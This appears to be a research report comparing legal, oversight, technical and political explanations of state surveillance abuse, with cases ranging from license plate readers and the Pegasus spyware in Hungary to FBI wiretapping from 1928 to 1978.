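# Law, Oversight or Engineering: What Predicted the Abuse of Past Surveillance Technologies

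## What counts as surveillance abuse, and what can limit it

State surveillance is the monitoring of people's communications, movements or records by public authorities. Police and intelligence agencies first opened letters and tapped telephones, later added street cameras and computerized registers, and now use AI models that can read and link records in bulk. Much of this monitoring serves purposes few people dispute, such as finding a stolen car or identifying a foreign spy. But officials have also used the same tools to follow former partners, harass protest movements and collect gossip about political rivals. They have done so far more in some places and periods than in others.

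One explanation for the difference is that abuse flourished where no statute forbade it. Another is that abuse depended on whether judges, auditors and other outsiders checked what the police did. Some engineers and legal scholars instead emphasize the technology itself, arguing that officials abuse tools that are cheap and easy to abuse.

License plate readers illustrate the disagreement. These cameras use software to record the plate, time and place of each passing car. A Kentucky police officer whose arrest was reported in August 2026 had allegedly used them more than 2,000 times to track an ex-girlfriend, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026). Police in New Hampshire may also use plate readers, but a state statute, New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, requires them to purge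 each reading within three minutes unless it led to an arrest or a similar outcome, or matched a missing or wanted person. An officer there who wanted to look up where an ex-partner drove last week should therefore find no record. By contrast, Flock Safety, which has more than 80,000 plate cameras across the United States, keeps most of its data for 30 days, VTDigger reported in 2026.

The New Hampshire example is only an illustration. The state's statute lets officers add plates by hand to the device's scan list, so an officer could still set a live alert on an ex-partner's car, though doing so would be unlawful. The statute also covers only plate readers, and in August 2026 *Monitor Investigates* described Flock poles with listening devices outside the state prison in Concord (Matherly, 2026). If the state has no recorded abuse, that might only mean that nobody has looked for it.

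### Four forms of abuse

Surveillance abuse is the use of a monitoring power against people for purposes other than its stated one, whether or not the law at the time allowed it. This definition treats surveillance itself as neutral. The sociologist Gary Marx does the same in *Surveillance Studies* (2015), where he writes that "context and comportment" make it good or bad.

The Kentucky allegation is of insider misuse, in which an authorized user searches or watches for private reasons. Ingraham (2026), in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, counts dozens of such reported cases in recent years. The agency typically gains nothing from this misuse and has some reason to stop it.

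Institutional abuse is misuse that an agency or government orders or tolerates as policy. The best-known American record is the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the final report of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organization, for more than 25 years in search of Communist connections, although a report from the first year found that the NAACP had a "strong tendency" to avoid them. The Internal Revenue Service kept intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups between 1969 and 1973 and opened tax investigations on political grounds. Army agents attended a Halloween party for schoolchildren because they suspected that a local "dissident" might be there. A supervisor who reads the search records can catch an officer who is stalking someone, but can do little about abuse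 ordered from above. The committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had permitted or encouraged essentially political intelligence work.

Outsiders can also break into surveillance databases. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, cites a finding by the Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank at New York University, that stored license plate data can be vulnerable to hacking. A thief or foreign intelligence service that gets into a police database can use it to monitor people for purposes it was never meant to serve.

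Repurposing that the law permits is the hardest form to classify. Repurposing means using data for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected, as when the US Census Bureau disclosed personal records in 1943 under a wartime statute. Critics usually call the gradual version function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but none had analyzed it. He defines it as a change in a system's proper activity that transforms the system without anyone quite noticing, and that people can therefore contest. It happens because, as *Digital identity architectures* (2023) observes, it is difficult to constrain what an organization does with data it has already collected. AI Now Institute argues that face recognition and other algorithmic systems are "built to be repurposed", and that nobody should therefore treat a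 new use as an accident.

Real cases shift from one form to another. The Church Committee described programs that began with narrow goals, such as preventing violence, and grew into what witnesses called "vacuum cleaners". One witness, who had coordinated a 1970 attempt to get the agencies wider powers, said that agents start by watching a young bomber, move on to a young picketer, and end up watching someone with a bumper sticker for the opposing candidate.

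### Why illegality is the wrong test

If abuse simply meant illegal surveillance, a legislature could abolish it by rewriting a statute. USLegal's *Surveillance Abuse Law and Legal Definition* first defines abuse more broadly, as surveillance that violates "the social norms or laws of a society", but within a few lines describes it as illegal.

Journalists in Hungary were among the targets of Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group sells to governments. The country's data protection authority, NAIH, investigated. Its *Findings of the investigation of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) concluded, according to Hungary Today, that the authorities had fully complied with Hungarian law. Prosecutors closed their own case in June 2022 on the same ground, according to Direkt36's *What happened in Hungary since the Pegasus spyware revelations*; the intelligence agencies had cited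 national security, and NAIH's full material stays classified until the end of 2050. Asked about the result in Köver's *Pegasus scandal in Hungary*, the head of Amnesty Hungary objected to loopholes in the system. NAIH may have read the law correctly. If so, a researcher who counted only illegal surveillance would record none for Hungary and conclude that the law had prevented abuse, when it had only permitted the surveillance.

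American investigators avoided the mistake of counting only unlawful acts as abuse. The Church Committee measured the agencies against the country's "Constitution, laws, and traditions", and its report has separate headings for "Illegal or Improper Means" and "Ignoring the Law". It also recalled that earlier government excesses, including the detention of 120,000 Japanese-Americans during the Second World War, had mostly been carried out openly and under a statute or public order. The Rockefeller Commission, which examined the CIA's domestic activities in the same period, separated "plainly unlawful" acts from those in a doubtful area between what the agency's mandate allowed and what it prohibited.

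The distinction has since become a contract term. In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on behalf of the AI company Anthropic to drop a ban on mass domestic surveillance. He argued that the government is already allowed to buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. His position depends on the view that a lawful use can still be an abuse. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quotes a former Pentagon official, Michael Horowitz, who blamed the quarrel on "personalities and politics" and thought the department's existing policies were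 sufficient.

The broader definition also has a weakness, because a stated purpose can be as vague as a statute. Attorney General Robert Jackson warned in 1940, in a passage the Church Committee quotes, that "subversive" activity had no definite standards like those for murder or larceny. A government can justify nearly any surveillance by giving "national security" as its purpose. Under the international human rights test that Media Defence sets out, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The last two requirements can rule out some of what a vague purpose would allow, though they lead to arguments about what is necessary. It also helps to look at who is targeted. Marwick argues in *Privacy Without Power* that privacy violations follow differences in power and fall most heavily on groups that others have labeled dangerous,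 such as Muslims after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### Three kinds of limit

A legal limit is a rule in a constitution, statute or court order that forbids a use of surveillance or sets conditions on it, such as New Hampshire's list of nine permitted purposes for plate readers.

Oversight means that people outside the operating unit, such as judges, inspectors, auditors, legislators or the press, check what it does. Vermont Public's *Vermont Cops Are Scanning More License Plates Than Ever* (2016) describes a simple example. Vermont officers could not search the state's central plate database themselves. They filled in a form, and staff at a separate intelligence center ran the search if they thought the request was legitimate.

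A technical limit is a property of a system that makes a particular use of it impossible, slow, expensive or visible. Germany's official COVID-19 app did not track locations, as 9to5Mac pointed out, so it held no list of a restaurant's guests for anyone to demand. Some of these barriers are unintentional. Listening to phone calls once took so much labor that most callers were protected. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls this kind of barrier a latent structural constraint.

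In practice the three are hard to pull apart. New Hampshire's three-minute purge is a legal rule that software carries out, and the attorney general may inspect the servers, ask a court to ban an offending agency from using the devices and have them confiscated. Without the statute, a police chief could choose a system that keeps everything for a month. Without the software, the rule would depend on somebody remembering to delete. If the attorney general never inspects, outsiders have only the agency's word that the deletion happens. (The police give up little for their main purpose, since a camera can check a plate against a watchlist in seconds; ACLU's *How to Pump the Brakes* recommends the New Hampshire law as a model for that reason.)

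Combining legal and technical limits can also weaken the technical one. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines an identity scheme for AI agents in China in which an authority needs legal process before it can trace an agent. It concedes that if the legal framework expands, "so does tracing", and that no protocol can solve this.

### What "predicted" can mean when cases are few

There are too few countries, agencies and scandals, and the records are too uneven, to build a reliable statistical model of surveillance abuse. We therefore use "predicted" in a modest sense. A limit predicted abuse if knowing its state beforehand would have helped an observer guess more accurately how much abuse there would be. To test this, we look at cases where one limit changed while the others stayed roughly fixed, and compare abuse before and after.

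Vermont shows how hard it is to tell whether a legal limit reduced abuse. The legislature passed a law on plate readers in 2013, but police scanning kept rising, and by the end of 2015 the count was 9.3 percent higher than two years earlier. New state rules followed in 2016. By April 2018 the state police and 17 other agencies had stopped using the readers, according to Seven Days' *Many Police Agencies in Vermont Stop Using License Plate Readers* (2018). A state police captain gave legislators two reasons, the rules and the potential cost of replacing the equipment, so the drop in use can't be credited to the rules alone. It also doesn't show that abuse fell.

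VTDigger later obtained search records and found that a regional intelligence nonprofit had looked up plates for Vermont police on cameras in other states more than 100 times since 2023. The 2013 law did not mention such a network, because none existed when the legislature passed it, and the state police said that their use of the information complied with Vermont's statutes. On the evidence so far, these searches were probably not abuse, because the ones VTDigger could trace concerned suspected crimes. One involved a man who later pleaded guilty to traveling for illicit sex after an officer had posed online as a 13-year-old girl. The searches still show that a limit on one tool can push its users toward another, which a study of only Vermont's own cameras would have missed.

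New Hampshire nearly provided a cleaner test. Its plate-reader statute was due to lapse on January 1, 2027, which would have removed the legal limit while the cameras, the police and the attorney general stayed in place. Legislators kept the statute by passing a bill that cancels its scheduled repeal (NH Liberty Alliance, *HB1059 (2026) Compare Changes*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on May 28, 2026 (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the use of number plate scanning devices*, 2026).

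Any such comparison is also subject to detection bias, because it counts only known abuses. Better checking uncovers more misuse, so a careful agency can look worse than a careless one. The New Bedford Light's *Beacon Hill starts to eye statewide guardrails on the use of Flock* reported that an officer in New Bedford, Massachusetts, had used Flock cameras to track a former romantic partner, and that an internal affairs investigation found a second officer who had abused the system. The investigation doubled the city's count, but the misuse it found had already happened. Ingraham's national tally rose from at least 14 cases to dozens after an update in August 2026. Some of the additions may be new incidents, but such a steep rise more likely reflects people searching harder.

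Secrecy, by contrast, leads to undercounting of abuse. The Church Committee wrote that the target of covert intelligence work "may never suspect" the government, and so the target may never complain. A low count is informative only if readers also know who looked for abuse and what records they had.

### Four questions for every case

Because the limits mix and the counts mislead, each case needs the same examination:

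1. Did the law forbid the use?
2. Did the design prevent it or make it costly?
3. Who else could see it?
4. What ended it?

A small German scandal shows how limits on surveillance abuse work. Luca was a private app that restaurant guests used to check in by scanning a code, so that health offices could warn them of infections. In November 2021, a man died after a fall while leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses.

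The law forbade what the police did next. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) explains that authorities could use Luca data only to trace infections. Luca's design also restricted access, since decryption required the consent of both the health office and the restaurant, but the police obtained both. At their request, the health office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant (Murphy, 2022, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*), which is presumably why the restaurant agreed. Investigators then contacted 21 potential witnesses. The data was available to release because Luca stored check-ins centrally. In CASA's *Discussion about digital contact tracking*, the security professor Thorsten Holz criticizes this central storage because it makes people's visits traceable.

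The record on the third question is thin. The health office took part, and the restaurant may not have known that the infection was fictitious. The 21 guests learned that the police had their details, but no judge or auditor appears in the accounts. An outcry over news reports in January 2022 ended the use of the data. The prosecutors apologized and promised not to use it further, The Local reported. DW reported that there were no other known cases of police obtaining the app's data for an investigation. The app's makers said they often received such requests and routinely refused them.

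## What legal, institutional and technical theories predict

A useful theory must predict where abuse will be common and where it will be rare, so that the historical record can prove it wrong. Explaining the Luca case afterwards is not enough, because almost any theory can do that. A lawyer could blame weak enforcement, an engineer could blame the central storage, and a political scientist would point to the outcry.

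### Law: courts that restore the balance

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, finds a pattern in the rules that courts have built on it, which look arbitrary. For example, police need a warrant to search a house but usually not to search a car. They also need one to listen to a phone call, but not to record the numbers a person dials.

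Kerr starts from an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Officers can watch people in public and question them, but they need probable cause for an arrest and normally a warrant to enter a home. New tools change how much power these rules give the police. Flashlights let officers see into dark places, for example, and telephones let conspirators confer without meeting where an officer might notice. Kerr claims that judges then try to restore the earlier level of police power. They loosen the rules when a technology mainly helps criminals, as they did for cars, and tighten them when it mainly helps the police, which is why officers need a warrant to point a heat-sensing camera at a house.

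Recent rulings on phones fit the theory well. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Kerr now calls equilibrium adjustment the Court's "adopted methodology", according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*. On June 29, 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* and held that obtaining even a few hours of location data is a search, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026).

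The theory fits other cases less well. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that it "does not easily explain many of the Court's cases". Kerr's reply, *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012), describes it as covering "much of today's Fourth Amendment law", which leaves room for exceptions. A harder problem is that some tools help both sides. The telephone lets conspirators talk out of sight of the officer on the street, but it also gives the police a line to tap. A court could tighten or loosen the rules in response, and either ruling would look like an adjustment.

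Kerr claims only that judges try to restore the balance, and takes no position on whether they succeed. He also wants the Supreme Court to wait until a technology has settled down before ruling on it. The wait can be long. The Court heard its first wiretapping case in 1928 but didn't require a warrant for tapping a call until 1967.

Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, doubt that legal corrections restore the balance. They argue that these corrections arrive late and apply only to future collection, so the government keeps what it has already gathered. Agencies can also avoid a new rule by buying data from companies. On this account, each new technology leaves the state able to see a little more than before.

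Either account predicts abuse only if we also assume that officials mostly obey a rule once a court or legislature has made it.

### Oversight: obeying rules and protecting liberty

The NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, is a useful case because it works hard to obey rules. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes the agency as "not a rogue enterprise". Schlanger (2014), in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*, explains why this compliance protects liberty less than one might expect.

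Schlanger calls the system that governs NSA surveillance "intelligence legalism". Its rules have the status of law, courts enforce some of them, and lawyers have a lot of influence. She thinks this was a real improvement on the lawlessness before the reforms of the late 1970s. But the people who run the system ask whether the NSA can lawfully do something, and seldom whether it should.

Schlanger writes in Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State* that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the NSA to limit its intrusions on Americans only as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows, so any such need outweighs privacy. More than a dozen offices were working on compliance or civil liberties when she wrote, but only the two newest and smallest considered whether the policy itself was wise. She also argues that court review can make reform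 harder, because officials cite it as proof that a program is appropriate as well as legal.

*Infiltrate the NSA*, in Democracy Journal, proposes giving more power to insiders who care about civil liberties, among other remedies. More broadly, scholars usually debate whether courts or legislatures should limit surveillance. Bellia (2011), in *Designing Surveillance Law*, thinks this debate takes both institutions as given, when their design affects how well they decide. For instance, a judge who hears only from the police will probably do worse than one who also hears from someone on the other side.

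If Schlanger is right, predicting abuse requires knowing both whether an agency has overseers and what they are allowed to question. An auditor who only checks searches against the rules has nothing to report when the rules permit the abuse.

### Engineering: what the machinery allows

The legal scholar Joel Reidenberg called the rules that technology imposes "Lex Informatica". Tien, in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, quotes his observation that "system design choices impose rules on participants". Lawrence Lessig, another legal scholar, made the idea famous by listing four things that regulate behavior: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he means the physical and technical setting. Tien repeats the example of a neighbor's air-conditioned house, left empty for the weekend. The lock on the door keeps an intruder out, while trespass law and the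 neighborhood's disapproval would punish the intruder afterward.

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden 2007) contrasts latent constraints, which nobody designed, with explicit ones such as a fence or an encryption program. A latent constraint used to protect the Social Security numbers and financial details in court files. To find them, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read thousands of pages. Hardly anyone would bother, so no legislature had to forbid it. Courts removed this protection, without a vote, when they put searchable files online.

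Surden argues that structural limits are harder to violate than laws but less durable. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but a car whose computer caps its speed at 100 miles per hour cannot go faster. However, a new technology can suddenly remove a structural limit, while a statute stays in force until somebody repeals it.

Surden borrows from economics the idea that people break a law when the benefit exceeds the expected penalty. If we add the effort that the misuse itself takes, an official will abuse a tool when

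B > C + p × q × F

where B is the benefit to the official, C the cost of doing it, p the chance that someone detects it, q the chance that punishment follows detection, and F the size of the punishment. Legislatures mostly set F. Oversight raises p, and design raises C or, by creating logs, p. Politics affects B and q. The four views then differ over which of these terms varied most between the places and periods with much abuse and those with little.

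The formula describes a lone officer's behavior better than an agency's, though an officer acting out of jealousy may not weigh the consequences at all. When superiors order the abuse, the chance of punishment (q) falls to nearly zero, so even a severe penalty (F) deters nobody. Taxpayers also cover the cost of the surveillance (C).

Julian Sanchez argues in Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* that systems outlast the intentions of the people who build them. He compares two societies with identical laws. In one, police may install a camera in a private home after a legal process. In the other, every home must already have a camera, which police may switch on after the same process. Most people would find the second society far more dangerous, because a later government would need only to change or ignore the procedure. Sanchez also quotes a manager at the phone company Sprint, who said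 that police had made 8 million requests through a web tool for locating phones in roughly its first year. The manager's staff could never have handled that many by hand.

Tien is sympathetic to the idea that design regulates people, but worries that they may not notice it. If a city removes payphones to hinder drug dealers, residents may never learn that anyone made a rule, so they can't argue about it. The same applies to a design that makes surveillance easy.

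### What it costs to follow one person

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to quantify Surden's idea. They started with *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", but he gave no figures.

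They first estimated that an FBI agent costs about $131,000 a year for 2,600 working hours, or $50 an hour. Secretly following a car through a city takes five agents in five cars, and each car adds about $5 an hour, for a total of $275 an hour. Installing a GPS device takes two agents an hour, and so does removing it. With a monthly fee of about $40, the total is $240 whether the device stays on the car for one day or 28.

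| Method | What the police pay for | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert car pursuit | Five agents, five cars | $275.00 |
| Radio beeper | Two agents following in one car, plus installation | $105.30 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $100 a day | $4.17 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $100 to start, then $25 a day | $1.19 |
| GPS device | Four hours of agents' time, monthly fee | $0.36 |
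| Phone location from Sprint | $30 a month | $0.04 |

The paper proposes a legal test based on these figures. If a new technique reduces the cost of the same surveillance to a tenth or less, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment should apply. Beepers don't meet this threshold, because covert pursuit costs only about 2.6 times as much as tracking with a beeper. GPS does, because tracking with a beeper for 28 days costs nearly 300 times as much as tracking with GPS. These results match how the Supreme Court treated the two devices on public roads.

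Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on which technologies one compares. Over a single day, GPS costs $10 an hour against $113 for a beeper, so it only narrowly triggers the test. AT&T's phone tracking costs more than GPS and would not trigger the test if GPS were the baseline. Bankston and Soltani avoid this by treating the two as one generation of technology and comparing both with beepers. More seriously, two successive fivefold drops would cut the price by a factor of 25 without either drop triggering the test. A Stingray, a device that imitates a cell tower to locate phones, doesn't trigger it either, because it costs $105 an hour, although it also collects data on other phones nearby.

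The figures exclude equipment purchases and the cost of reviewing the data, which AI has since reduced. The phone companies' prices date from 2009. Most importantly for this report, the estimates measure how much surveillance the police can afford, not how often they misuse it.

GPS trackers increased the number of people the FBI could follow. After the *Jones* ruling, the bureau said it had 3,000 trackers in use. Following that many people secretly by car would take 15,000 agents, and it had 13,785. An officer who wanted to follow an ex-partner could hardly have borrowed a five-car team, so the old costs probably protected people well against insiders. They protected people much less well against agencies. The FBI investigated the NAACP for decades in an era of paper files, despite the expense. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani concludes that once the cost approaches zero, only outdated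 laws will limit surveillance. That conclusion overlooks oversight, which can make even a free search risky for the person who runs it.

### Politics: power decides

In their 2011 book *The Executive Unbound*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that only politics restrains an American president. *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* (Mortenson, 2014), a hostile review, quotes their view that legal constraints are "weak or nonexistent in times of crisis". Applied to surveillance, their theory predicts that governments watch their opponents when they feel threatened and can get away with it. In this view, statutes and system designs depend on who holds power and have little effect of their own.

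Just Security's *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules*, a reply to Schlanger, describes surveillance agencies' attention to law as a way of bending it. Politics can also reshape technology. Sanchez describes how the United Arab Emirates threatened in 2010 to restrict BlackBerry phones unless their maker gave the government easier access to encrypted messages. The threat came weeks after the arrest of an 18-year-old who had used BlackBerry's messaging service to plan a protest over gas prices. The company agreed to accommodate several authoritarian governments.

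Mortenson answers with case studies from Jack Goldsmith's book *Power and Constraint* (2012). He reads them as showing that presidents complied with legal rules that conflicted with their own policy goals and their supporters' wishes. He thinks this happens because many Americans, including officials, care about legality. Posner and Vermeule seem to allow that law can matter if powerful people make it a priority. But a political theory that counts respect for law as another political preference can't be proved wrong. The version worth testing is that officials with a motive and enough support will act regardless of the rules. Researchers can check this statistically by comparing countries.

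### Objections and replies

Critics of the engineering view point out that a government can order design changes. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) recounts several attempts. In the 1990s the NSA promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let investigators obtain the keys from two government bodies. The Department of Justice alone bought 9,000 of the devices to help create a market. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the plan, companies expected foreign customers to refuse a product that only Washington could unlock, and the plan failed. BlackBerry's maker gave in to government demands, but in 2016 Apple fought court orders to write software that would disable an iPhone's defense against passcode guessing. The FBI then found another way into the phones, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel Apple.

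These cases suggest that a technical limit is only as strong as somebody's ability to refuse orders to weaken it. But an order cannot recover data that a system has deleted or never stored, which gives New Hampshire's three-minute purge an advantage over a rule that merely restricts searches. Governments may also change designs in secret. Monteiro notes that after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA, commentators suspected the agency of planting a weakness in a random number generator used for encryption. Cryptographers are now working on "lawful-surveillance protocols", which would give investigators access without making everyone else's data less secure. If they succeed, protection against abuse will depend even more on the people who authorize the access.

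Law can fail when the officials it binds ignore or suspend it. Pluralistic's *The Best Defense Against Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis* (2022), an essay by Cory Doctorow, concedes that the rule of law "works well, but it fails badly". Doctorow argues that people need both law and private technology, so that when a state disregards its own laws, they can organize and force it to obey them again. But that technology first needed legal protection. Doctorow credits a free speech lawsuit, *Bernstein v. DoJ*, with defeating American restrictions on publishing encryption code after technical arguments and business lobbying had failed.

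Another objection is that law requires judgment, which code cannot supply. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which give a definite answer once the facts are known, from principles, which judges must weigh. Copy-protection software can enforce the rule against unauthorized copying, but it can't determine whether a critic or teacher is making fair use of a passage, so it blocks lawful copying too. In surveillance, "delete after three minutes" is much easier to program than "necessary and proportionate." The usual reply is that software should enforce the definite rules and keep reliable records of everything else for people to judge. That helps only if somebody reads the records, and Schlanger's point about what overseers may question applies here too.

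### Rival predictions

Each view implies something that the record could contradict.

| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Law restores the balance | Abuse of a new tool peaks before the first firm rule and falls afterwards, even if the tool and the overseers stay the same | Abuse continues at the same rate under a clear ban, or falls before any rule exists |
| Law lags and power accumulates | New rules curb later collection, but officials go on misusing older data or buy what they may no longer collect | Agencies delete old data after a ruling and don't find substitutes |
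| Oversight | Compliance checks reduce rule-breaking, while lawful abuse continues until someone entitled to question the policy learns of it | Rule-breaking is as common with checks as without, or agencies with only compliance staff give up abusive but lawful programs |
| Engineering | Abuse jumps when a tool becomes cheap, though the law hasn't changed, and stays rare where the system lacks the data | Cheap, capable systems run for decades with little misuse despite good records, or abuse is just as heavy with costly tools |
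| Political power | Abuse rises when governments feel threatened, whatever the law or design, and reforms follow a shift in power | Officials with a motive and political support hold back because of a rule or because the data doesn't exist |

The theories' predictions differ most clearly when some limits on surveillance are strong and others are weak. Suppose a police force has a cheap database and a strict statute, but nobody reads the access logs. If officers mostly obey the law, there should be little abuse. Surden's theory implies a good deal of abuse, mostly by individuals with private motives. Schlanger's also implies a good deal, because nobody is checking compliance. Now suppose a government wants to watch its opponents with an expensive tool that no statute covers. The engineering view predicts that it will watch only a few important targets, while the political view predicts that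 it will find the money to watch more.

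## Archives on wiretapping in the United States, 1928 to 1978

Between 1928 and 1978, Congress, the Supreme Court and the White House changed the rules on wiretapping several times, while the technology changed very little. That makes wiretapping a good test of whether statutes control abuse. If they do, abuse should have fallen after Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, and again after it required warrants in 1968.

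### How a tap worked

A pair of wires connected each telephone to the phone company's local exchange, and anyone who could reach those wires could listen. The Church Committee's *Final Report* (1976) describes how the FBI did this in Washington. An agent told a phone company employee that the bureau had authority to tap a certain number. The employee assigned a pair of wires in the cable from the exchange to the FBI's field office, where agents attached a recorder. One employee testified that the agent simply told him this, so the company had only the agent's word that the tap was authorized.

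Listening to a phone line took much more work than getting access to it. Two agents generally monitored a line in eight-hour shifts, recorded the calls and typed a summary each day. Nobody told them exactly what to look for, so they wrote down a lot, including what they heard about the target's sex life. Their supervisor disliked empty summaries and asked for at least one item a day. Hidden microphones took even more work, because agents had to enter the room to plant them, usually with a key from a landlord, hotel manager or neighbor, and then listen from nearby.

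Wiretaps are still expensive. The average wiretap in 2025 ran for 47 days and cost $92,963, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. That is roughly $2,000 a day, compared with less than $9 a day for the GPS tracker in Bankston and Soltani's estimate.

### How a ban became a permission

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from taps on suspected bootleggers. It held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect conversations if agents listened without trespassing. The FBI's predecessor had a stricter rule, and its manual listed wiretapping among "unethical tactics". But in 1930 the Bureau of Prohibition, which tapped phones regularly, joined it in the Justice Department. The attorney general, who heads the department, did not want one bureau to tap while the other could not, so in 1931 he let both do it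 with senior approval.

Congress then appeared to forbid wiretapping. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 made it a crime for any person to intercept a wire or radio communication and "divulge or publish" its contents. The Supreme Court applied the section to federal agents in two rulings, both called *Nardone v. United States*. The 1937 ruling barred prosecutors from using what agents heard on a tap, and the 1939 ruling extended the bar to any evidence that the tap had led them to.

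The Justice Department's lawyers got around the ban by arguing that the word "and" made it illegal only to both intercept a call and divulge it. In their view, an agent who tapped a line and reported to a superior had not divulged the call, because its contents stayed inside the government. Attorney General Robert Jackson told a congressman in 1941 that this meant "any person, with no risk of penalty, may tap telephone wires". The listener could also act on what he heard. Congress knew of this interpretation and did nothing about it.

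Jackson had earlier taken a stricter position, banning all FBI wiretapping in March 1940, but President Franklin Roosevelt overruled him within three months. In a memorandum of May 21, 1940, Roosevelt conceded that wiretapping was "almost bound to lead to abuse of civil rights" in ordinary times, but authorized it against people suspected of "subversive activities". He asked Jackson to keep taps to a minimum and limit them to foreigners as far as possible. The next year Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, approved a tap on the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce.

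In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew Roosevelt's memorandum, but left out the sentence limiting wiretaps to a minimum and, as far as possible, to foreigners. He also added a new category, cases "vitally affecting the domestic security", and Truman signed the request. An aide noticed the omission in 1950, and the White House drafted a correction but never issued it, for unknown reasons.

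The rules for microphones were even looser than those for wiretaps. In 1954 Attorney General Herbert Brownell let the FBI plant microphones, by trespass if necessary, whenever the bureau thought the national interest required it. Agents needed his approval for each tap but not for each microphone. Brownell also asked Congress to legalize national security taps without a warrant. The House of Representatives amended his bill to require one, the Justice Department withdrew its support, and the old arrangement continued for more than a decade.

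### The yearly counts

The Church Committee had access to the FBI's internal memos, its written requests to attorneys general and papers in presidential libraries. It also took testimony from people who had approved or run the taps. For individual cases, its staff compared the reason the FBI gave at the time with what the bureau knew and what the tap produced. In November 1975, Attorney General Levi gave the committee yearly totals in *Prepared Statement of Hon. Edward H. Levi*, some of which are in the table below.

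| Year | Rules on taps and microphones without a warrant | Taps | Microphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Section 605, as the Justice Department read it; Roosevelt's memorandum | 67 | 25 |
| 1945 | Same rules, last year of the war | 519 | 186 |
| 1954 | Truman's wider wording; from May, microphones at the FBI's discretion | 322 | 99 |
| 1960 | Same rules | 115 | 74 |
| 1964 | Same rules | 260 | 106 |
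| 1966 | Attorney general approves both, for six months at a time | 174 | 10 |
| 1971 | Warrants for criminal cases; exception for national security | 101 | 16 |
| 1974 | Exception only for cases with a foreign connection | 190 | 42 |

The totals count a tap again in each year it continued, and again if agents removed and reinstalled it. The totals from before 1968 include criminal investigations, while the later ones cover only intelligence work. Most of the warrantless surveillance in the last 15 years of the period apparently targeted foreigners and foreign establishments. The case files are a better guide to abuse, because the totals measure only how much the FBI listened.

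### Whom the FBI listened to

In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved taps on Martin Luther King's home and two office telephones because of possible Communist infiltration of King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference. More taps followed, and FBI agents planted at least 15 microphones in King's hotel rooms in 1964 and 1965, some of them specifically to collect personal information, according to internal memos. In December 1964 the FBI sent other agencies a paper on alleged Communist influence in the civil rights movement, with a section on King's private life. The Church Committee wrote that "no serious argument can be made" that King endangered national security.

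The same surveillance also produced political intelligence. At the Democratic convention of August 1964, black Mississippians challenged the state's all-white delegation, which embarrassed President Lyndon Johnson. The FBI tapped King's hotel room and bugged the office of a student civil rights group, then told the White House which governors King planned to call. The aide who received the reports said he had not known they came from taps.

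Other targets had even less to do with subversion. The Kennedy administration wanted to know who was lobbying Congress over sugar imports in 1961 and 1962. There was some evidence of improper foreign influence, but the FBI also tapped a congressional staff member's phone and put a microphone in a congressman's hotel room. The bureau later concluded that its surveillance had "contributed heavily to the administration's success" in passing the sugar bill it wanted.

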